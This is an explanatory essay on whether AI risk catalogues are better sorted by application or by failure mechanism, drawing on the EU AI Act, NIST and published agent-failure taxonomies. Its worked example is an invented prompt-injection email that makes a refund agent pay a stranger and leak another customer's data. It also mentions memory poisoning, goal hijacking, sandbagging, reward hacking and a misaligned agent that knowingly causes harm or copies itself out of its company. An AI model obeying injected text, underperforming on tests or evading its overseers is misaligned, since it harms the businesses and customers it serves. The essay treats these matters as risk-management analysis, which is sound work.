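# Sorting AI Risk Catalogues by Application or by Failure Mechanism

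## What is a risk catalogue, and what can it be sorted by?

A risk catalogue is a published list of the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm, arranged in categories. Some authors call theirs a taxonomy, others a framework or a repository. Companies, universities and governments all produce them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 74, nearly all from after 2020, and drew 1,725 entries from them.

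Every risk catalogue has an index, which is the feature used to sort its entries. The index can be the application, meaning the task or sector in which people use the system, with headings such as hiring, medicine and cyberattack. It can also be the failure mechanism, meaning the process by which a system, or the people and systems around it, comes to behave harmfully. Headings would then include misread instructions, badly specified goals and automated agents interfering with each other. The choice matters little for software with a single job, because its applications are easy to list. It matters more for general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks that their developers did not list in advance. A list of their applications has no natural end, and some of their failures will be ones that nobody has recorded yet.

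### What people use catalogues for

A team about to release a system has to find out what could go wrong with it, and an existing list of risks is an easy place to start. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe how this is usually done. The team draws risks from published lists or from experts and affected people, then enters them in a risk register, ideally with the scope, assumptions and methods behind each entry so that an auditor can trace how it was produced. They also cite Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, who recommended taxonomies in 2023 as a way to reduce blind spots, but cautioned that they take a long time to build and can give a false impression of completeness without data behind them.

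Once a risk has a name, a manager can make someone responsible for it and decide how urgent it is. Testers also need risks to be named. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents a catalogue for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools as well as producing text. It advises engineers to consult the catalogue while designing an agent, security staff to use it to plan trial attacks before launch, and governance staff to use it as an overview. Microsoft revised the catalogue a year later in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), adding seven categories and telling red teams, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to treat all seven as mandatory.

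Catalogues also let people compare findings, provided that they use the same words to mean the same things, which they often don't. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" refers to a model leaking its training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) argues for a common vocabulary by pointing to older industries such as aerospace and healthcare, where risk management has long depended on one.

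One index is unlikely to suit all of these uses. A manager dividing risks among departments will probably want them sorted by application, since organizations tend to arrange departments by product and sector. A tester will probably want them sorted by failure mechanism, because testers need to know what to try.

### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent, built on a general-purpose model, to answer customer-service emails. The agent looks up customers' orders and can issue refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval.

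A shop receives an email about a late parcel. Below the complaint is an instruction, formatted to look like a note from the shop's staff, for the agent to refund the sender $180 and include the details of a certain order in its reply. The shop owes the sender nothing, and the order belongs to another customer. The agent pays the $180 and sends the stranger that customer's name, address and purchases.

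The case is invented, but the attack method is common. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection, which means that a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. Microsoft calls it cross-domain prompt injection and found, after twelve months of trial attacks on working agents, that it was still the most reliable way to gain initial access.

### Hazards, events and harms

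The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a vocabulary for risk management, ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. Its main terms are these:

- Risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad.
- A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else.
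- A hazard is a source of potential harm.
- An event is an occurrence, or a change in a particular set of circumstances.
- A consequence is the outcome of an event, in so far as it affects objectives.

ISO 31073 does not define harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines it as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The guide also defines risk more narrowly than ISO 31073 does, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

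In the shop, the risk sources include the agent's access to every customer's order, the rule that nobody reviews refunds under $200, and the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear. The events are the payment and the reply. The consequences are a loss of $180 and the disclosure of someone's address to a stranger. Under the guide's definition of harm, the lost money might count as damage to property, but the disclosure is not damage to health, property or the environment, so a cataloguer who took the definition literally could not record it as a harm. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which adapts the ISO terms to AI, notes a related mismatch between ISO's documents, which treat risk from the organisation's point of view, and the European Union's AI Act, which is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

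"Hazard" is harder to define. Ziosi and colleagues use the word only for a property, condition or state that can itself do damage once something activates it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. They contrast hazards with risk sources that are not harmful in themselves, such as poor data or unclear authority over decisions. This distinction is less clear for AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts a model's capabilities as hazards because people can use them for good or bad ends, but concedes that the choice is partly subjective. In Chin's weapons example, the hazard is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, the event is the release of an agent of that kind, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For most AI failures, it is more useful to define a hazard broadly, as a condition that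 can lead to harm if circumstances are unfavourable. The shop has created such a hazard by giving an AI agent that reads what strangers write access to money and records.

### Faults, errors and failures

The ISO terms don't describe what happens inside the system between the arrival of the email and the payment. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the more detailed terms that computer engineers use, which form a chain of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors disappear before they affect anyone. An attack from outside is an external fault,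 and it can do damage only if the system also has an internal fault that allows it to, called a vulnerability.

The refund agent has been vulnerable from the start because its model processes the shop's instructions and the customers' emails as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish which words carry authority. The doctored email is the external fault. The error is the agent's working state after the model processes that email, because it now contains a task the shop never set. The failure occurs when the agent orders the payment.

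The chain then continues into the next system, because the failure of one component acts as a fault in any component that depends on it. The payment system receives a well-formed request for $180 from a trusted source, and pays. The request is therefore both a failure of the agent and an external fault for the payment system. If the amount in the email had been $500, the $200 limit would have blocked the request, and the agent would have failed without the refund service as a whole failing.

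Avižienis and colleagues use "failure mode" for the form that a departure from correct service takes, such as wrong content or late delivery. An observer could describe the mode without looking inside the system, for example by reporting that the agent paid a refund the shop did not owe. The mechanism is the explanation for the failure. A misread order number could also cause a wrong refund, and the mechanism in the email could also have led to a deleted account. Catalogues often don't separate modes from mechanisms, and many of Microsoft's "failure modes" are closer to mechanisms in this sense.

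Both terms depend on a standard of correct service. Engineers call this standard the design intent, a statement of what a system or part is supposed to do. The shop can write one for its refund agent fairly easily, but the developer of the underlying model would find it much harder.

### Four places to file one incident

A cataloguer can index the refund incident in four ways: by application, by failure mechanism, by harm domain (the kind of interest damaged), or by the actor or intent behind the event.

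| Index | What the cataloguer wants to know | Where the refund incident goes |
|---|---|---|
| Application | What task were people using the system for? | Retail customer service; on the attacker's side, fraud |
| Failure mechanism | How did the system come to misbehave? | Outside text taken as an instruction |
| Harm domain | What kind of interest suffered? | The shop's money; another customer's privacy |
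| Actor or intent | Who brought it about, and on purpose? | A human outsider, deliberately |

The four are largely independent, as small changes to the story show. If the agent worked at a hospital's appointment desk and a planted sentence made it release a patient's record, the application would change but the mechanism would not. If the sender were an honest customer forwarding an old message from the shop that happened to contain the words "refund this order in full", nobody would intend harm, so the entry under actor or intent would change, but the agent would go wrong in the same way. If the agent instead confused two order numbers and nothing in the email caused the mistake, the money and the address could still go to the wrong person, but the mechanism would be different.

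Published schemes exist for each index. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework provides for profiles of particular uses, with guidance for sectors such as finance or healthcare. Microsoft's catalogue leans towards mechanisms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) gives examples of the other two in its survey of earlier work. Renee Shelby and colleagues sort by five kinds of harm, and Roman Yampolskiy sorts by whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

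In practice, most popular catalogues sort by more than one thing, so "by application" and "by failure mechanism" are best read as descriptions of a catalogue's main index. The 2022 catalogue by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, among the most widely used according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, has six groups. One of them, socioeconomic and environmental harms, is a kind of damage, but another, malicious use, is defined by who acts and why. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose list of domains consists mainly of effects but includes system failures, which are a cause. Even Microsoft's catalogue has a top level that depends on results. It classes a failure as a security failure if the system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, and as a safety failure if it harms users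 or society.

### Double counting and coverage

Mixed indexes make it easy to double count a failure, because it can fit several categories or several stages of one causal chain. The refund incident could appear as "prompt injection", "fraud", "financial loss" and "privacy breach", and a reader who took the four entries for four risks would overestimate how many risks the catalogue contains. A single entry can carry several labels without double counting, and a good record of this incident would mention both interests it harmed.

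Coverage is the share of real or possible failures for which a catalogue has a usable entry. The entry must be usable because a catch-all heading such as "other harms" would cover every failure without helping anyone. The share is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of possible failures. Collections of past incidents are an imperfect substitute, since they often depend on voluntary reports, which Ziosi and colleagues warn may favour failures that attracted public attention over those that were likely or severe.

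A catalogue's categories can overlap and still leave out some risks. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), an AI safety test built around Korean cultural risks, criticises the 13 scenario-based categories of an earlier test, MM-SafetyBench. Economic Harm and Fraud both include financial damage, and Physical Harm and Illegal Activity both include violent acts. The categories also leave little or no room for anthropomorphism, in which users treat a system as though it were a person. *KSAFE-MM* proposes a rival scheme sorted by how harm arises, which is a motive to find fault with the earlier one, but the overlaps are fairly clear from the category names.

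### What counts as a new failure

A catalogue's users will also want to know whether it can reveal novel failure modes, but what counts as "novel" depends on the baseline. In 2025 Microsoft used the word for failures unique to agents, which nobody had observed in generative AI systems that do not act as agents. This baseline is narrow because it compares agents only with other generative AI. One category from the following year, inter-agent trust escalation, covers a compromised agent that lies about its identity or permissions to the agent coordinating the work. This failure may be new to AI agents, but Microsoft likens it to a known problem in ordinary software, the "confused deputy", in which someone tricks a program into using legitimate powers that they lack themselves.

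In *Emerging risks and horizon scanning*, the European Food Safety Authority says that an emerging risk can come from a newly identified hazard, or from new or increased exposure or susceptibility to a known one. The equivalent distinction for AI is between a new mechanism and an old mechanism in a new setting. Strictly speaking, only a new mechanism is a novel failure mode.

A cataloguer must still decide how finely to describe a mechanism. A loose enough description would group the refund incident with a decades-old attack in which people typed text into web forms and careless sites ran it as a database command. With enough detail, every incident is unique. A workable rule is that two failures share a mechanism if the same causal account explains both and the same kind of control would interrupt both. Programmers dealt with the database attack by keeping commands and data strictly apart,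 which isn't possible with a language model that reads both as one stream of text. By this rule, prompt injection was a new mechanism when it first appeared, and the refund incident was the same mechanism in a new setting.

The strict definition counts only new mechanisms, which biases the comparison against indexes sorted by application. People could use such an index to find a dozen dangerous new settings and none of them would count, even though a known mechanism can do its worst damage in a setting where nobody expected it. A fair test has to record new mechanisms and new settings separately.

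## What do catalogues sorted by application catch, and where do they fail?

The European Union's AI Act contains a legally binding catalogue sorted by application. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in the Act's *Annex III*. The annex lists 25 uses in eight areas.

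| Area | Listed uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Recognising people's emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in the supply of water or electricity |
| Education | 4 | Deciding who gets a place at a school or university |
| Employment | 2 | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services and benefits | 4 | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | 5 | Predicting whether someone will reoffend |
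| Migration, asylum and borders | 4 | Examining visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | 2 | Helping a judge to research the law |

No entry in Annex III describes how a system fails. A hiring tool belongs under employment whether it learned a prejudice from old hiring decisions, misreads foreign diplomas or follows an instruction that an applicant hid in a CV. The annex determines who must look for failures but not which failures to look for, so the company that provides the tool has to identify and assess these risks itself.

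The list also repeats some applications. Polygraphs and similar tools appear under both law enforcement and migration, as does software that assesses the reliability of evidence.

### Intended purpose

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose can bring it onto the Annex III list. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in documents such as instructions and sales material. The provider must classify the system before it goes on sale, and cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. The provider can claim an exemption for a system that does not profile people, for example if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task.

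Small differences in purpose can change whether a system counts as high-risk. Software that scores individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk, but under the draft guidelines software that assesses only companies' finances is not, even if both run on the same model and make the same mistakes. The shop's refund agent is not high-risk either, because none of the 25 uses covers customer service in a shop. The same agent, with the same vulnerability, would be high-risk if a hospital used it to sort emergency patients by urgency.

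General-purpose systems often have no specific purpose to examine. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user then defines the intended purpose, and that a user who chooses a high-risk use may take on the provider's legal duties. Under the draft guidelines, it also matters whether the provider's documents present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently excluding high-risk uses. If the duties do pass to the user, the company responsible for looking for failures will probably know the use well but have little understanding of the model.

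### Separate rules for general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the proposal distinguished between unacceptable, high and limited risks. The Parliament and the Council of the EU then added a chapter on general-purpose models, among other changes. In the final Act of 2024, the rules for AI systems depend on the risks they pose, while the rules for general-purpose models depend on what the models can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that a code of practice for these models also directs developers' attention to a model's tendencies.

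The EU therefore kept its list of uses and added a second index. The addition makes sense because one model could serve many of the 25 uses and many unlisted ones. But the legislators were deciding whom to regulate and how, so their choice is only indirect evidence about which index reveals new failures.

### Annex III in late 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It left the 25 uses unchanged but postponed the duties attached to them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In the preamble, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. As of December 2026, no company has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements because of Annex III, so nobody knows how well the list works in practice.

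The entry on critical infrastructure may have changed in scope even though its wording did not, because it covers "safety components" and the Omnibus redefined that term. Software that a utility uses solely to optimise performance or make its service more efficient no longer qualifies, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

The Omnibus also covers customers who become providers by putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The original provider must now tell them about the system's "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly ruled out changing the system to a high-risk use. A law that sorts systems by use therefore relies on developers to keep track of how their systems fail.

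A different part of the Act lists banned systems. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to that part has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to systems that providers intend for this purpose, and to systems without adequate safeguards if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of their design, training or capabilities. A general-purpose image generator can fall under the second condition even if its provider never mentions nudity. To cover such generators, the legislators had to consider how a system behaves as well as its intended purpose.

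### NIST's profiles and developers' safety frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves more of the cataloguing to others through the use-case profiles in its voluntary risk management framework. According to Ziosi and colleagues, NIST asks organisations to specify why they are building a system, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting matter. A bank and a hospital will answer differently, and a good profile can use sector knowledge that a model developer lacks.

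Such a profile has the same difficulty as Annex III with general-purpose systems, which have no fixed use. Like the EU, NIST supplemented its sorting by use to cover them. Its 2024 profile covers one technology, generative AI, across sectors. It counts people's behaviour and interaction with AI, including misuse and unsafe repurposing, among the sources of risk.

Companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set out what a model would have to be able to do before the company applied stronger safeguards. The 2025 editions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on AI research, according to Ziosi and colleagues. OpenAI's also covers cyberattacks. The companies call these categories capabilities, but they are harmful applications, because each is named after something a person might use the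 model to do, such as making a weapon or breaking into a network.

A single application heading, such as biological weapons, can cover several failure mechanisms. An attacker could trick the model into answering a question it should refuse, or steal the model and run it without safeguards. A developer could publish a model whose safeguards anyone can remove, or an agent could pursue a dangerous experiment while carrying out an innocent research task. Better refusals would help against trickery but not against theft.

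The frameworks include more than applications. OpenAI's, for example, also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test, and the undermining of safeguards. Both describe how a model misbehaves, whatever task it is doing. Ziosi and colleagues object instead that thresholds based on capabilities stand in for risk and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. A framework can have a "biological weapons" heading without estimating how many people would try to make one, which is the kind of information that makes sorting by application worthwhile.

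### What depends on the application

The best argument for sorting by application is that the seriousness of a failure depends on where it happens. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of Annex III, considered several incidents with AI cameras that detect traffic offences or monitor crowds. It judged these uses less risky than the police uses already in the annex, mainly because traffic offences usually lead to administrative penalties, which are less intrusive than criminal ones. Similarly, the AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes it as high-risk elsewhere, even though the software could be identical.

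Acceptable levels of risk also depend on the activity. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A single figure like this would make no sense for "misread instruction", because an assistant that misreads one request in a thousand might be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but intolerable for dispatching ambulances.

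The application also determines who is at risk and whom to consult, which nobody could work out from the name of a failure mechanism. For autonomous vehicles, a standard from the engineering association IEEE lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the people whose interests a developer should consider.

Which regulator supervises a system also partly depends on its application. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. A company therefore couldn't use a catalogue that omitted applications to find out which regulator supervises its system.

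Sorting by application can also bring new settings to light. In mid-2025 the European Commission asked companies, researchers, charities and members of the public whether Annex III needed changes. About a fifth of the 547 respondents suggested additions or questioned whether the list needed new areas. The concerns the Commission reports include software for screening tenants, collecting debts, pricing home insurance and deciding on forced evacuations. People who know housing or insurance could notice these omissions without knowing how a model works. The consultation asked about uses, so these are all new settings, but any of them could involve a mechanism that testers have known for years.

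### Six mechanisms, 48 entries

A catalogue of applications becomes repetitive once it records how each application can fail. Suppose a cataloguer knows of six failure mechanisms: hidden instructions in outside text, misread requests, invented facts, badly specified goals, skewed training data and interference between agents. Covering them in each of Annex III's eight areas would take up to 6 × 8 = 48 entries, though some combinations may never arise. Separate lists of mechanisms and areas would need only 6 + 8 = 14.

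Combining *m* mechanisms with *a* applications produces up to *m* × *a* entries, while listing them separately produces only *m* + *a*. The difference grows quickly as either list gets longer.

| Mechanisms | Applications | Combined entries, at most | Entries in two separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 areas | 48 | 14 |
| 7 | 8 areas | 56 | 15 |
| 6 | 25 uses | 150 | 31 |
| 7 | 25 uses | 175 | 32 |

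A newly discovered seventh mechanism would therefore add one entry to a list of mechanisms but up to 25 to a catalogue arranged by Annex III's uses. Annex III itself stays short because it does not record mechanisms. The repetition occurs instead when providers assess their own systems, since companies in 25 lines of work may each have to discover prompt injection for themselves.

Repetition can hide a pattern, which is a bigger problem than the extra paperwork. If one mechanism causes two incidents in each of eight sectors, every sector has two odd accidents on file, and only someone who reads all eight files will notice that all sixteen have the same cause. This matters most for a new mechanism, because nobody has a name to search for yet.

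Some of the 48 entries would still be worth having. A doctored email could cost a shop $180 or kill a hospital patient. The shop can cap refunds, but the hospital has no equivalent safeguard for deciding which patient to treat first. A safety officer might reasonably want a separate entry for each setting, even though the mechanism is the same.

### Failures that belong to no particular use

Some failures, such as sandbagging, have no natural place in a list of uses. A model that hides its abilities during a test makes the results unreliable for every application that depends on them, not just for one use such as hiring or credit scoring.

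Catalogues sorted by application can also miss interference between agents. Under the draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one if they work together towards a high-risk purpose, and the European Commission applies this to agents too. But suppose two companies' purchasing agents keep reacting to each other's orders until both have bought far more stock than anyone wanted. Each agent has an ordinary commercial purpose and they share no purpose, so Annex III has no entry for what they do together.

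A cataloguer could add a heading for failures that can occur in any use, but would then have to sort the entries under it by some other feature, most obviously the failure mechanism.

Incident records give a rough idea of how often harms match none of the listed uses. For its review, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents from a database of mostly media reports run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. About 30% needed closer analysis, and about a third of those, or roughly 380, concerned Annex III's areas. The listed uses probably covered a substantial portion of these. A "considerable number" fell within an area but didn't clearly match any use listed there, and many of those involved political disinformation, mostly deepfakes.

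These figures show that even a broad heading such as "justice and democratic processes" can contain a common problem that none of its listed uses clearly describes. They don't measure how much of the world's AI harm the list covers. Almost half of the 3,791 incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, often because they concerned copyright, data protection or military AI. The European Commission also avoided giving precise proportions because the incident summaries were so short.

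### How long an amendment takes

A list of uses can always be extended, but the Act's procedure for extending it is slow.

The Commission must consider every year whether Annex III needs changes. It can add a use by delegated act, which doesn't require a full new law, if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. Adding a ninth area would take new legislation, and the Commission's first review of the areas themselves isn't due until August 2028.

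Self-help chatbots, which offer emotional support but are not medical devices, are an early test case for the procedure. A member state asked whether they should count as high-risk during a consultation that began in May 2025, and members of the public raised similar concerns that summer. In its review, published in May 2026, the Commission concluded that most of these chatbots fit none of the listed uses. It recommended further monitoring and proposed no change to Annex III. If the Commission adopted a delegated act at the start of 2027, the act could take effect between April and July, or sooner if the Parliament and the Council both cleared it early. That would be about two years after the question came up, and it assumes that the chatbots fit one of the eight areas, which is doubtful.

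Legislators can move faster when they want to. In the same review, the Commission described sexual deepfakes as a potential gap in the Act's prohibitions that needed further analysis. The Omnibus closed the gap two months later. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it came into force about eight months later. The ban applied four months after that. But the incidents that the Commission examined dated from January 2024 to May 2025, so the harm was on record at least 18 months before the ban applied, which is enough time for developers to release several new models.

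Besides being slow, the procedure requires evidence of harm. The European Commission says that an addition must be justified by a "demonstrable and comparable risk", and that novelty or public concern is not enough. When a member state raised concerns about AI for personalised learning, the Commission decided that most systems for independent learners did not qualify, partly because it had found no incidents involving them. This rule is sensible for a legislator who wants to avoid burdening harmless products, but it means that a new use will usually join the list only after it has hurt people, which is too late for someone trying to find failures before they happen.

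## What does it mean to sort AI risks by failure mechanism?

Legislators add uses to Annex III only once they have evidence of harm. Listing a failure mechanism could give people earlier warning, because a mechanism that caused trouble in one use may do so in others. But people who compile catalogues "by cause" mean different things by "cause".

For example, there are at least four true explanations of why the refund agent paid a stranger $180, each at a different level.

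| Level | Why the agent paid | Who could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Training cause | Training taught the model to follow instructions, but not to tell reliably whose they were | The model's developer |
| Behavioural tendency | The model follows instructions wherever they appear | The developer, or the shop by screening emails |
| Interaction between components | The agent could both read strangers' emails and order payments, and the payment system trusted it | The engineers who connected the parts |
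| Organisational cause | Nobody at the shop reviewed refunds under $200 | The shop's managers |

A cataloguer could file the incident under any of the four causes and fairly claim to have sorted it by mechanism, but the choice affects which other failures are grouped with it. Under the organisational cause, for example, it would be grouped with a refund that went to the wrong customer because the agent confused two order numbers, since nobody at the shop would have reviewed that refund either.

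### Who introduced the danger, and when

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) was one of the earliest attempts to classify AI dangers by cause. It identifies eight pathways, based on whether a system becomes dangerous before or after deployment and which of four causes is responsible: someone's intent, someone's mistake, the system's environment, or the system independently modifying itself. Slattery and colleagues later used this classification as the starting point for the MIT AI Risk Repository's Causal Taxonomy.

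The "cause" in this grid is whoever or whatever introduced the danger, and it doesn't specify how the system goes wrong. One of Yampolskiy's examples is a hacker who flips a sign in a medical system's objective, so that it tries to maximise cancer cases. The grid classes this as a deliberate act after deployment. If a programmer flipped the sign by mistake before launch, or a cosmic ray flipped the stored bit, the case would move to a different cell each time, even though the mechanism would be the same and the same check on the objective would catch it.

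Conversely, the cell for mistakes that show up after deployment groups problems that have little in common beyond being accidents, such as misheard voice commands, conflicting orders and systems that build huge infrastructure for trivial goals. Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems fit several cells, and he put each in the most likely one.

The grid is more useful to someone deciding whom to guard against. Yampolskiy mainly argues that deliberately malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of flaw.

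### Where the design went wrong

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, not malice, and sorts them by where in the design process things went wrong. It identifies three such places and five problems, and illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot learns by maximising a reward, which is a score defined by its designer.

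| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees one |
| The right objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it can't ask about every object |
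| The objective is right but the learning is flawed | Unsafe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the learning is flawed | Distributional shift | Use habits from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

These are mechanisms in a fuller sense than Yampolskiy's because each explains how a system comes to behave badly and suggests an experiment. For example, if the robot stops covering messes once its designer changes the reward, reward hacking was probably the cause.

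The scheme depends on a designer who had a particular objective or task in mind, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines an accident as a harmful departure from it. This suits a cleaning robot better than a general-purpose model. The five problems also leave out events around the system, such as a manager ignoring a warning. The paper is a machine learning research agenda and doesn't try to cover such things, but people also use it as a taxonomy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) therefore compared three of the problems with real cases, looking for aspects that existing frameworks don't adequately address.

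### Groups that share a remedy

Google DeepMind's researchers had a more practical reason for their grouping. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They argue that risks belong together if similar measures would reduce them, and arrive at four areas. One of their examples is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line. With small changes, the example can illustrate all four:

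- **Misuse:** a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm that its developer does not want. A saboteur tells the agent to overload the line.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes such harm. The agent has the record showing that the line needs maintenance, and overloads it anyway to meet a target.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. The agent has no idea that the line needs maintenance. This is DeepMind's original version.
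- **Structural risks:** harm arises between several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one of them would not have prevented it. Many companies' agents draw power at the same moment, each for a sensible reason.

The damage is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. DeepMind proposes to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, through vetting users, monitoring requests and protecting the model from theft. For misalignment, it proposes better oversight during training and, in case that fails, controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider. Ordinary testing should prevent most severe mistakes. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone.

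Shah and colleagues say that the four areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and may leave things out. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The refund incident also belongs in two areas, since the sender meant harm and the agent didn't recognise that. For mixed cases, the researchers recommend combining the measures for each area.

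A larger problem is that a remedy for one area can make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although others could in principle avoid this. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do something terrible. A company with separate teams for misalignment and misuse would therefore need someone to check whether each team's fixes worsen the other's risks. This weakens the idea that each group of risks has its own separate remedies, though it doesn't make the grouping wrong.

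The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control, which DeepMind would mostly separate into mistakes and misalignment. One level down, the report stops sorting by cause. It divides malicious use into applications such as cyberattacks, and systemic risks into effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. Chin surveyed many overviews of catastrophic AI risk and found their choice of categories fairly subjective.

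### Failures of agents

DeepMind's areas are too broad to help a tester decide what to try. Bryan, Severi and colleagues give much more detail in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the full version of Microsoft's 2025 catalogue. They list 27 failure modes, of which they consider 10 new to agents. The other 17 also occur in other AI systems.

To find them, the team attacked working agents, reviewed code and interviewed developers. It also identified five abilities that most agents have to some degree: acting autonomously, observing an environment, changing it, remembering, and collaborating with other agents. It then considered how systems with these abilities might fail, including systems that nobody had built yet. An agent with memory, for instance, can be vulnerable to memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets the agent to store a malicious instruction and act on it later.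 One can identify this risk without knowing whether the agent will work in a shop or a hospital.

The 27 entries describe several different kinds of things. "Hallucinations" (invented facts) are a behavioural tendency. "Agent impersonation" is an attack on the interaction between components, "incorrect permissions" is a configuration error, and "insufficient transparency and accountability" is at least partly an organisational problem. "Organizational knowledge loss" looks like a consequence, and the whitepaper also lists "knowledge loss" among the possible effects of failures.

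Microsoft acknowledged a similar problem when it revised the catalogue in 2026. The first version had not sufficiently distinguished how an attacker compromises an agent from the attacker's aim of redirecting the agent's goal. The revision therefore added "goal hijacking", in which instructions that look like part of a legitimate task quietly change the agent's goal. This separates the two ideas, but the new entry is still named after what the attacker achieves.

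Another way to build a catalogue is to start from records of failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied teams of agents built on large language models. From 150 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did during a task, they derived 14 failure modes in three categories: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. They then used this taxonomy to label more than 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks for building such teams.

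They also checked whether different people would assign the same labels, which few cataloguers do. Their measure, kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Cemri and colleagues reached 0.88. If annotators would have agreed half the time by chance, that means they agreed in 94% of cases.

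This is a strong result, but people can largely apply these labels by reading a trace. The 14 modes include repeating a step and losing the conversation history, which are failure modes in the engineers' sense, not mechanisms. The agreement doesn't show that the annotators would also have agreed on why an agent repeated itself.

A sample of 150 traces may also be too small to reveal rare modes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into a separate taxonomy with 17 broad categories and 26 detailed labels, then tested how many of these would appear in random samples of the runs. Samples of 50 runs recovered all the broad categories but only about 81% of the detailed labels. Samples of 500 recovered about 95% of the labels, and even samples of 2,000 sometimes missed one. The rarest labels included sycophancy, in which a model agrees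 with others when it should not.

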